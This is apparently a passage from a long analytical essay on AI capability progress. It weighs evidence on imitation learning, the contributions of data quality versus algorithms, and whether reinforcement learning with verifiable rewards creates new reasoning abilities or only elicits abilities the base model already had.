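Physical Intelligence made a stronger case in April 2026 with *π0.7*, a paper about a model that controls many kinds of robot. The company's engineers asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task they had collected no demonstrations for. The robot managed part of it after a few false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The engineers then used those instructions to train a planning component that could give the robot the steps in the person's place. They also searched the training data for the source of this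 ability and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some material from a public dataset, all of which they considered quite different from the task.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagreed. In the public recording, a robot arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. Putting in a sweet potato instead requires little that the recording doesn't already show. According to The Decoder, the company concedes that it can't determine with certainty which tasks are new, but replies that in practice it makes no difference whether a robot generalized or adapted something similar. That may be true for someone using the robot, but the difference matters for forecasting, because a company that needs a near-identical recording for each appliance will progress more slowly than one that doesn't.

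I find the laundry result from the same model more convincing.

The engineers had recordings of a small two-armed robot folding T-shirts, but none of a pair of heavy industrial arms doing it. The model still folded T-shirts with the industrial arms, succeeding 80% of the time according to The Decoder. The two machines differ so much in size and shape that copying the recorded movements would not have worked. The company also asked the people who had recorded the original demonstrations to try the industrial arms for the first time. They averaged 375 hours of practice operating robots and did about as well as the model.

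Even here, people had shown the model what folding a T-shirt involves. Levine says there is arguably nothing profoundly new in his phonetic recipe. According to a summary by youngju.dev (2026), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds that imitation recombines what people already know, so it is unlikely to produce new scientific discoveries. This is the best reply to the argument from recombination, because no combination of existing skills will solve a problem that requires a concept nobody has.

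Most of the 8.25 trillion combinations are useless for any given problem, so a model that can carry out the right one may still be unable to find it.

### How an imitator can surpass the people it imitates

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model trained to imitate people can outperform the most skilled of them: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization.

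*Skill denoising* works like a vote. Suppose five experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{5-k} = 0.309+0.360+0.168 \approx 0.84$$

The majority is right 84% of the time, although no expert is right more than 70% of the time. With 25 such experts, it is right 98% of the time.

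Training a model can have the same effect as this vote without anyone organizing one. If 70% of the texts about a question give one answer, the model learns to give that answer a probability of about 70%. A developer can then have it always choose the most probable answer, instead of giving that answer only 70% of the time. Abreu and colleagues tested this with invented facts, which the model could not have already learned. Each of 100 simulated experts knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. The model trained on their writings got over 80% right, because the errors were scattered across different wrong answers and the right answer was usually the most common. They also cite a chess model that imitated players rated 1000 and played at a rating of 1500. By the usual rating formula, it would score about 95% against those players.

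Voting doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. If five experts all learned from the same faulty textbook, their majority answer will repeat its errors.

*Skill selection* can help there if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor the reverse. On an even mixture of questions, each is right 70% of the time. If the lawyer writes 80% of the legal texts and the doctor 80% of the medical ones, a model that gives each answer as often as it appears in the texts will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time in both fields. If they wrote equally about both fields, the model would be right only 70% of the time. In the experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own fields.

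*Skill generalization* produces answers that no expert has. One expert knows that Ana wrote a certain novel, and another knows that Ana was born in Quito. Neither can say where the novel's author was born, but a model that has learned both facts might be able to.

Combining facts from different experts' fields turned out to be much harder. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's field. It learned the single facts almost perfectly but correctly answered only 34% of two-step questions that crossed fields, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. More varied wording raised this to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate step, it got over 60%, because the remaining question was one that some expert could answer. Written chains of thought therefore help partly by breaking a combination nobody has seen into steps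 that somebody has seen.

These results are evidence against assuming that skills are fully separable. A model that had learned both facts and could freely combine them would have answered nearly every question correctly. Accuracy also rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training, so the model seems to have learned to combine facts partly from those examples. The model had only a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), far fewer than today's models, but earlier work cited in the paper found that larger models of the time were no better at combining facts they had learned.

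A supporter of the knowledge explanation can accept all of this and reply that a model can surpass every individual without surpassing their pooled knowledge. Denoising finds the answer the sources agree on, and selection finds the answer of whoever knows most. Generalization can go beyond what anyone has written, but only to conclusions that follow from it. In principle, a committee of all the experts could have reached the same answers if it had unlimited time to compare notes.

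No such committee exists, and a model that did its work in a minute would be very useful. But the gains from pooling shrink as the pool grows. Going from one expert to five raises accuracy from 70% to 84%, and going to 25 raises it to 98%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Pooling can explain why a model is better than its teachers, but not why each new model is better than the last, unless the pool grows or the models get better at combining what is in it. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover *skill discovery*, in which a model acquires a skill that none of its sources had.

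### Training against reality

Skill discovery requires some standard other than human judgment. Tom Cunningham had earlier treated chatbots as stores of shared human answers, and in February 2026 he added a second kind of model in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026). He calls a model *knowledge-sharing* if its developer trained it with human judgment as the standard of what is right. Such a model rarely gets beyond human expertise, because a rater who prefers the expert's answer will mark down a better one that no expert would recognize. Developers train *knowledge-creating* models against the real world, as in RLVR, where a test can measure whether a program runs faster. Cunningham regards the two kinds as ends of a continuum and thinks that models are moving from the first towards the second.

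He predicts that the two kinds of model will differ in how much they gain from more computing power on a single problem. A user can learn what an expert would think from one query to a knowledge-sharing model, and a hundred more queries add little. With a knowledge-creating model, it can be worth using billions of tokens on one problem if the solution is widely useful.

Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and an automatic check recognizes a success. The chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is then $1-0.999^N$.

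| Attempts | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Without the check, 1,000 attempts produce about 999 wrong answers and one right one, with no way to tell them apart. The most common answer, which is the one denoising would choose, would probably be wrong. If the chance of success on each attempt is zero, no number of attempts will produce a right answer.

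Cunningham cites a task in which Claude Opus 4.6 sped up a piece of code 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software through which a model works) and 427-fold with an experimental one. He also cites AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite an algorithm to improve it. AlphaEvolve has found better methods for scheduling work in data centers.

But high returns to computing power are weak evidence about a model's training. The calculation requires a way to check answers when the model is in use, and it would work equally well for a model that had only imitated people, provided that model sometimes produced the right answer. The prediction is therefore better at distinguishing problems that have a good check from those that don't than at distinguishing the two kinds of model.

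Training against checks may also improve the attempts themselves, which matters more for the problem-solving explanation. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that under RLVR models spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations and going back and forth until they work it out. This would make it easier to find the right combination among trillions. A model that tries promising combinations first might raise its chance of success per attempt from one in a thousand to one in ten, and would then need a hundredth as many attempts.

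One of Byrnes's reasons for calling RLVR a small adjustment, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, is that an hour of computing spent on it conveys orders of magnitude less information than an hour spent on imitation. But a little information can go a long way when the model already has the skills. Specifying one combination of five skills out of 1,000 takes only 43 bits, about as much information as 43 coin tosses. So RLVR could be a small change to the model and still let it solve problems that no person had shown it how to solve. (Experiments that compare models before and after RLVR are the place to look for whether it does.)

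Cunningham also warns that tests of this ability can mislead, because many problems that look new are versions of well-known ones. A delivery company's scheduling puzzle, for example, may be equivalent to a textbook optimization problem with a standard best method. A reasonably clever model will recognize the problem and apply that method, and an examiner who has never seen the puzzle may credit the model with inventing a solution. He suggests using problems too strange to translate into textbook ones, or asking models to improve on the best known methods.

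The most serious limit on training against reality is that automatic checks exist only in some domains. A computer can check in seconds whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests, but not whether a company should enter the Brazilian market. If the company does enter, the results may take five years to appear, and people may still disagree about whether it was the right decision. Cunningham thinks that models could make very good films if there were a good enough automatic check of what people like, but such a check would be hard to build. Developers can have another model grade such work against written criteria, but then the standard is again human judgment or an imitation of it.

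Scientific answers can be checked, but checking is often slow and expensive because somebody has to run an experiment. Cunningham argues that how much this matters depends on the structure of the problem. Thinking won't reveal a stranger's telephone number, because each number is a separate fact that someone has to look up. But a few laws and a modest number of observations are enough to work out nearly all the positions of the planets, even though these also look like a vast number of separate facts. He notes that many domains that seemed to be like the telephone directory turned out to be like the planets, so that thinking harder can replace a great deal of data. In fields that really are like a telephone directory, better problem-solving won't replace the missing observations. In fields without a good check, models can improve in this way only if what they learned on checkable problems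 carries over.

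## How much of the measured progress comes from better training data

If models improve mainly by absorbing human knowledge, better training data should account for much of the measured progress. The usual measurements can't show whether it does, because they divide progress only into growth in *training compute* (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) and *algorithmic progress* (a fall in the compute needed to reach the same capability).

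Suppose that in 2020 a developer needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain score. Three years later, another developer uses the same design but removes spam and duplicate pages from the training text, and reaches that score with 25 units. Forecasters would usually count this as a fourfold algorithmic gain, although only the data improved. Beren Millidge considers the term "algorithmic" misleading for this reason. Forecasters apply it to all progress that compute doesn't explain, and he thinks most of that progress comes from better data.

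### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected over 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predicted the words in standard collections of Wikipedia articles and newspaper text.

Researchers call this kind of prediction error *loss*. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with a model that reads "I really like" and has to predict "chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 25%, its loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. At 50%, the loss is 0.69. The loss on a whole text is the average over all its tokens.

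Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to these results. In simplified form it is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N e^{at})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{bt})^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the amount of training text and $t$ the date in years. $E$ is the loss that no model can get below, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much size and text help. $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which models get more out of each parameter and each piece of text over time. Designs and text both improve over time, and the formula has no separate term for text quality, so $a$ and $b$ include the gains from both.

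The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which is a 2.83-fold gain per year and a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. The total gain would be about 9 million-fold at 5 months but only about 300-fold at 14 months. In the conference version of the paper, Ho and colleagues give a wider interval of 2 to 22 months, at a lower confidence level of 90%.

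The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could badly bias the result. Ho agrees in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

Comparing two models doesn't separate the effects of data and algorithms either. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes the difference to DeepSeek's algorithms, but the two companies also trained on different text.

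### Tracing the gain to particular inventions

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes to language models since 2012 made training more efficient. They took a small model of modern design, put back older parts one at a time, such as an older way of keeping track of word order, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested reduced it 7.9-fold together, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

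The researchers added generous estimates from other papers for changes they hadn't tested, including better data, but the total still came to only about 76-fold. That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so they checked whether some inventions matter more in larger training runs.

Until 2017 most language models were LSTMs, which process text one word at a time and carry a summary forward. The *Transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models, can use any earlier word directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute used for large models in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain.

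The second scale-dependent change concerned how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised using most of any additional compute to make the model larger. In 2022, a DeepMind team showed with its Chinchilla model that developers should increase model size and text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this correction had improved compute efficiency 3.7-fold by 2023.

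Gains of this kind multiply, so the natural way to compare them is to count doublings. The whole 22,000-fold gain is about 14.4 doublings.

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 59% |
| Dividing compute between size and text | 3.7× | 1.9 | 13% |
| All other named changes | 2.6× | 1.4 | 10% |
| Unexplained | 6.5× | 2.7 | 19% |

The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. Together, the named changes give 3,360-fold, which is 81% of the total on this scale. People still quote figures from an earlier version of the paper, which traced 6,930-fold to named changes, of which 2,700-fold depended on scale. That accounted for 88% of the total and left a gap of only 3.2-fold.

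The revision shows how sensitive the result is. The researchers trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ operations and extrapolated to about 10²², five orders of magnitude further. Suppose the LSTM's loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.07 and the Transformer's as compute to the power −0.09. The Transformer's advantage then grows as

$$C^{\,1-0.07/0.09} \approx C^{\,0.22}$$

where $C$ is compute. Over five orders of magnitude that multiplies the advantage by 13. If the LSTM's exponent is −0.08 instead, the advantage grows by a factor of only 3.6. A small error in measuring small models thus becomes a large error in the estimate for big ones.

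Steven Byrnes (2026) also argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that, because of scale dependence, the usual method would have recorded algorithmic progress every year even if everyone had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute. The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs would have kept growing with compute. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, have probably produced less than a tenfold gain. That would be about 30% a year, far less than the 183% a year implied by a halving time of eight months.

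### Why this doesn't refute the data account

Readers have cited the Gundlach paper both for and against Millidge. Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data, so their experiments could not have found a gain from better data. They also left the published estimates for data, up to threefold, out of their final total because these were too uncertain. Both choices weaken the case against Millidge, which is that the paper seems to leave data at most the last row of the table. And if the 22,000-fold estimate is ten times too high, as Whitfill's criticism suggests it might be, the named changes account for more than the whole gain they were meant to explain.

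The larger problem is that both studies measure loss, a model's error in predicting text. Data can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer who adds 100,000 worked algebra problems to the training data should expect better algebra, but not better predictions of newspaper articles. The researchers who made the 22,000-fold estimate say in an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that their approach doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, which developers can tune models to perform.

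One of Gundlach's co-authors has made a similar point online. The paper doesn't claim that data must fill the remaining gap, nor does it claim to explain broader improvements in capability. In the co-author's personal view, many specific changes have led to many specific differences in what models can do, and these are hard to count in the same units.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own codebase that the models had not trained on. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out, even though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of that improvement must have come after pretraining, unless the measurement is misleading. It might be, because the sample of code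 was small and the models split text into tokens differently.

GPT-4o and o3 are another example. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that base-model loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so it cannot measure such gains.

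Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the progress in models that anyone can download does not show up in loss. He compared 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base versions predicted text equally well, capability still rose about 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the best open models improved overall. A study of loss would therefore miss about half of recent progress in these models. Some of that half could come from new data, such as tasks for reinforcement learning, and some could come from better training methods.

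Pretraining has since become more important again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The published curve plots loss against date, not compute, so we can't tell from it whether better text, better designs or larger training runs caused the acceleration.

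### Varying the data and the design separately

Byrnes used nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy, to make a rough estimate of how much data contributes to performance on tasks. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggested that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat learned from carefully selected educational text.

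Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, guessed rather than measured the eightfold gain from data, to see whether his account was plausible. On a logarithmic scale, that gain would account for 45% of the total gain excluding cheaper hardware, and 56% of the gain from data and learning algorithms alone.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han came close to running the test that Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. They trained a model with every combination of recipe and text, including the 2019 recipe (GPT-2's) with 2025 text and the 2025 recipe with 2019 text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice.

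Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Data accounts for about two-thirds of the gain if we add the logarithms of the two reductions, but together they overstate the total. Moving from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 reduced compute 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying 12 by 3.7 would give.

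Data's share of the gain therefore depends on which change we count first. If we count the new data first, it accounts for a 12-fold gain out of the total 15-fold, or 92% on a logarithmic scale, and the new recipe adds 1.25-fold. If we count the new recipe first, it accounts for 3.7-fold and the data adds about 4-fold, which makes data's share 52%. Neither order is more correct, so the experiment supports any share from about half to nine-tenths.

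It is the best direct evidence for Millidge's claim, though the models were tiny by current standards. The largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a thousandth of the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated their 352-fold gain. Improvements to the Transformer recipes that matter mainly in larger runs were unlikely to show up at that size. Patel and Han also point out that much research on model design has aimed to make huge training runs possible by keeping them stable and within the chips' memory. Their method doesn't count this as progress.

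The gain Patel and Han measured from better data may also shrink at larger scales. Junk in the training text does a lot of harm to a small model, which has little capacity, but a large model may have room for both the junk and the useful text. There is some evidence that the gain persists up to a point as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison with training runs 10 to 1,000 times larger than Patel and Han's. Its creators reported a tenfold gain in efficiency from their new dataset, although most older web datasets differed from one another by no more than threefold.

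The choice of test also matters. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, did much worse in Patel and Han's experiment than the 2019 web pages it was meant to improve on. Patel and Han attribute this partly to the test questions, which are in ordinary English prose, so training on patents or code does little to help answer them. A test of programming or patent law would probably have ranked the two collections differently.

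### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Better data" can mean several things, and the knowledge explanation doesn't depend on all of them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes *quantity*, *quality* and *coverage*. More text of a kind the developer already has, such as more encyclopedia articles, adds quantity. Adding text that teaches the same skills at a higher level improves quality, as does removing the worst text. Data that includes previously missing knowledge or skills adds coverage. For example, a developer may have thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one, so a step-by-step recording of an analyst building one would add coverage.

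Quantity probably explains little of the 12-fold gain in Patel and Han's experiment. Their largest runs needed only about 6 billion tokens by the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, and the 2019 collection already had about 9 billion. Most of the newer collections were selected from the same general web crawl, so the gain came mainly from selecting better text. The experiment didn't include text written by paid experts or generated by other models.

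Better data selection supports one part of the knowledge explanation. A model trained on well-chosen pages absorbs more useful human knowledge for the same compute, which fits the explanation. But this experiment is almost no evidence for or against the claim that progress in a field must wait until somebody makes the records, because better selection doesn't require anyone to write anything new.

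Some gains in data quality also come from models rather than people. In *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. This gain would count as data in an accounting that separates data from algorithms, although distillation adds no human knowledge to what the larger model learned.

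Conversely, some gains credited to algorithms may come from absorbing more human knowledge. Chinchilla's correction counts as an algorithmic gain in the table, but in practice it meant training on more text. The Transformer may also have helped partly by absorbing more from a large corpus than an LSTM could. So even if algorithms accounted for a large share of the progress, that would not by itself show that models had become better at solving new problems.

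Differences in what the training data covers probably explain some of the uneven results that developers report. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the company Magic, reports that Magic's training recipe needs 47 times less compute than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra to predict unseen code equally well, but only 15 times less for mathematical reasoning. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, it needs 48 times less for code and 127 times less for mathematical reasoning. If Magic's advantage came only from a better learning algorithm, its size against each rival would probably vary less between subjects. A likely reason for the variation is that the rivals trained on different amounts of mathematics, though Magic doesn't separate the effects of data and algorithm.

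### What share the evidence allows

Comparing the Ho and Gundlach studies suggests that better data accounts for between zero and about a fifth of the gain measured by loss up to 2023, if we take the 22,000-fold figure and the extrapolation at face value. For easy tasks and small models, data's share is between half and nine-tenths. I know of no public experiment that varies data and design separately at the scale of current models, so the share there could be outside both ranges.

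Reinforcement learning makes these estimates more uncertain. Ho's best guess is that software, including data and later training stages, now improves efficiency about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. Neither estimate separates data from algorithms, and a reader of the MIRI paper objected that a few models that used compute unusually inefficiently drove its result.

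Byrnes leaves RLVR out of his efficiency figures because he doesn't think efficiency describes what it contributes. A reply to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that it does, since a small model trained with RLVR can match a larger one trained without it. Even Millidge accepts that real algorithmic progress has recently begun to contribute more, for example through the methods that made reinforcement learning work. He also credits data for their success, because base models first had to become good enough to earn some reward.

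Even if better training data turns out to account for most of the progress, it would still be an open question how far the resulting abilities extend beyond that data. A clearer textbook can improve a student's results by helping her memorize more answers or by teaching her a method that works on problems the book never mentions.

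## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

RLVR depends less on demonstrations than any other stage of training, because the model finds its own way to each answer. Any abilities it adds after pretraining would be ones nobody showed the model, which would count against the view that progress comes from absorbing human knowledge. But RLVR may only get the model to use abilities it had already learned from human text. Reinforcement learning can create abilities without human examples in some settings, as it did with AlphaZero in chess. A language model, however, learns from an enormous amount of human writing before RLVR starts, so it is hard to tell what RLVR has added.

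### Giving the base model more attempts

A base model might solve a certain problem 1% of the time, and its RLVR-trained version 80% of the time. Anyone who tried each model once would probably conclude that training had created the ability. With 300 attempts, though, the base model has a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts *pass@k*. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

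$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@k is averaged over a set of problems, so a model that scores higher with one attempt per problem can score lower with many. For example, a base model might solve one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, then after RLVR solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second.

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 99.7% |
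| After RLVR | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern in real models. They compared open models, mostly of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, RLVR raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell.

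Lucky guesses could produce such a result. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would get 64% of them right at least once in 1,024 tries. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25 problems from a school mathematics set, and for 5 out of 6 from the AIME, leaving out one unclear case. The results for programming followed the same pattern, and programs rarely pass a full set of tests by luck.

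Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, and it beat its base model at every number of attempts. In these experiments, imitation, unlike RLVR, expanded the set of problems a model could solve, as the knowledge explanation predicts.

### Variety, longer training and larger models

A model can become a better reasoner and still score below its base model at pass@256, because RLVR makes its attempts more alike. If it keeps repeating one method that fails, it may miss a problem that a weaker model eventually solves by trying different methods. To test whether this explained the gap, Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of a trained model's output until it was as varied as the base model's. The trained model did slightly better, but the base model stayed ahead.

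The study's claim that the trained model's solutions already exist in the base model has weaker support. The base model assigned very high probability to those solutions, but the study tested only two problems, and its measure is an average over all the tokens in a solution. In *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*, an online discussion of the study, one reader objected that a solution that restates much of the question would score well on this measure even if its few decisive steps were improbable. Other readers noticed that on a benchmark the models had not trained on, some RLVR methods stayed ahead of the base model until somewhere between 500 and 1,000 attempts.

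The training runs were also short. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on tasks including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. *ProRL* (2025) reports that the model learned to solve some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The graphs stop at 256 attempts, so a model that succeeded once in 10,000 attempts would usually have appeared to fail every time. The starting model had also been trained to imitate the reasoning of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment did not test RLVR on a model trained only on human text.

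*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at pass@256 for models from three families. The method finds problems at the edge of what the base model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. This is evidence that training that includes RLVR can widen the range of problems a model solves, but much weaker evidence that RLVR does so by itself, since the teacher's guidance is close to a demonstration.

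These are all early results on small open models, and the leading developers have trained far larger models with far more RLVR. The closest thing to a test on leading models is a rough recalculation of METR's time horizons in the same online discussion, which counts a task as done if the model succeeded in any of eight attempts.

| | GPT-4 | o1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 minutes | 39 minutes | 7.8× |
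| Eight attempts | 24 minutes | 151 minutes | 6.3× |

The one-attempt and eight-attempt horizons grew by a similar factor from GPT-4 to o1. If o1 had only learned to do on the first attempt what GPT-4 could do in eight, its one-attempt horizon would have been about 24 minutes, and its eight-attempt horizon would have grown little. But o1 may well have had a better base model than GPT-4, so this comparison can't separate the effect of RLVR from that of better pretraining.

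### Getting the gain without the training

If a base model already has the abilities, it may be possible to bring them out without further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to do this by favoring the answers to which the base model assigns the highest probability. Their method, *power sampling*, raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results to add up to one. If one answer has a probability of 60% and another 40%, these become 84% and 16%. Listing every possible answer to a mathematics problem is impossible, so the method approximates this calculation. The model writes an answer, then rewrites everything after a random point. The method keeps or discards the new version depending on its probability under the base model, and repeats the process.

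The results for a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters were:

| Method | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Base model, less random output | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| After RLVR | 78.5% | 53.7% |

The RLVR version was trained only on mathematics, so the programming column shows how it performed outside that subject. In mathematics, just making the base model's output less random produced two-thirds of the gain that RLVR did, and power sampling produced most of the rest. At least in this small training run, RLVR seems mostly to have made the model give its own best answer more consistently.

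Power sampling did not match RLVR on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 120 AIME problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). RLVR raised the success rate of a model with 4 billion parameters from 10.0% to 19.3%, while power sampling gave no consistent improvement.

They then had the base model write solutions, but used the trained model's top choice for the next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at about 4% of tokens, or roughly 250 in a typical solution. The success rate rose to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from RLVR. The trained model always started with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start that way, with no other changes, gave 35% of the gain.

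The base model could evidently do most of the work once something else had made the key choices, which favors the view that the abilities were already there. But it did not make those choices by itself, and using its own first choices at the same points gave a success rate of only 14.7%. So RLVR had added something that sharpening the base model's preferences did not add.

Another experiment at first seemed to show that RLVR hardly matters. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of slightly different copies of a model by adding small random numbers to all its parameters. They kept the 50 copies that did best on practice problems and combined their answers by vote. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same training compute. Random changes were also more likely to improve larger models. Gan and Isola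 concluded that after good pretraining, many small changes to a model's parameters make it better at a given task, so almost any search will find one.

However, part of the improvement came from better answer formatting, and 50 votes give a large advantage over a single answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports that strong base models do as well when they answer many times, with the right amount of randomness, and take the majority answer. Voting therefore explains most of the gain. The results still show that small base models can do better than their single answers suggest, but they provide little evidence about what RLVR changes.

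### Learning when to use a reasoning move

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked inside the models for what RLVR changes. They recorded the internal activity of RLVR-trained models as they wrote out their reasoning, and used a small neural network to sort this activity into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning move, such as checking an intermediate result or going back to an earlier step. For each kind, they searched for a pattern of numbers that, when added to the base model's activity, makes it perform that move.

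They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the solution. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the trained model's activity determined which move to trigger. If RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use moves it already has, the hybrid should do almost as well as the trained model.

Across four pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the hybrids closed 76% of the gap between the base model and the trained one, with the researchers intervening at only about 5 to 12% of tokens. Triggering moves at random closed 20 to 28% of the gap. For models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, the hybrids closed 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly teaches a model when to use moves it already has, whereas imitation can teach it new ones.

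The results behind the 76% average differ greatly between small and large models. On the two harder mathematics tests, the hybrids closed about 93% of the gap for the two smallest models but only about 52% for the two largest. Much of what RLVR added to the larger models is therefore unexplained. The unexplained part could include new moves, or the patterns could be too crude to reproduce the old ones well. The researchers also fitted the patterns to the trained model's choices of next token, so the patterns may have carried some of what that model had learned into the hybrids.

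Byrnes treats this study as a good default picture and remains open to the possibility that longer training does more.

### What readable reasoning shows

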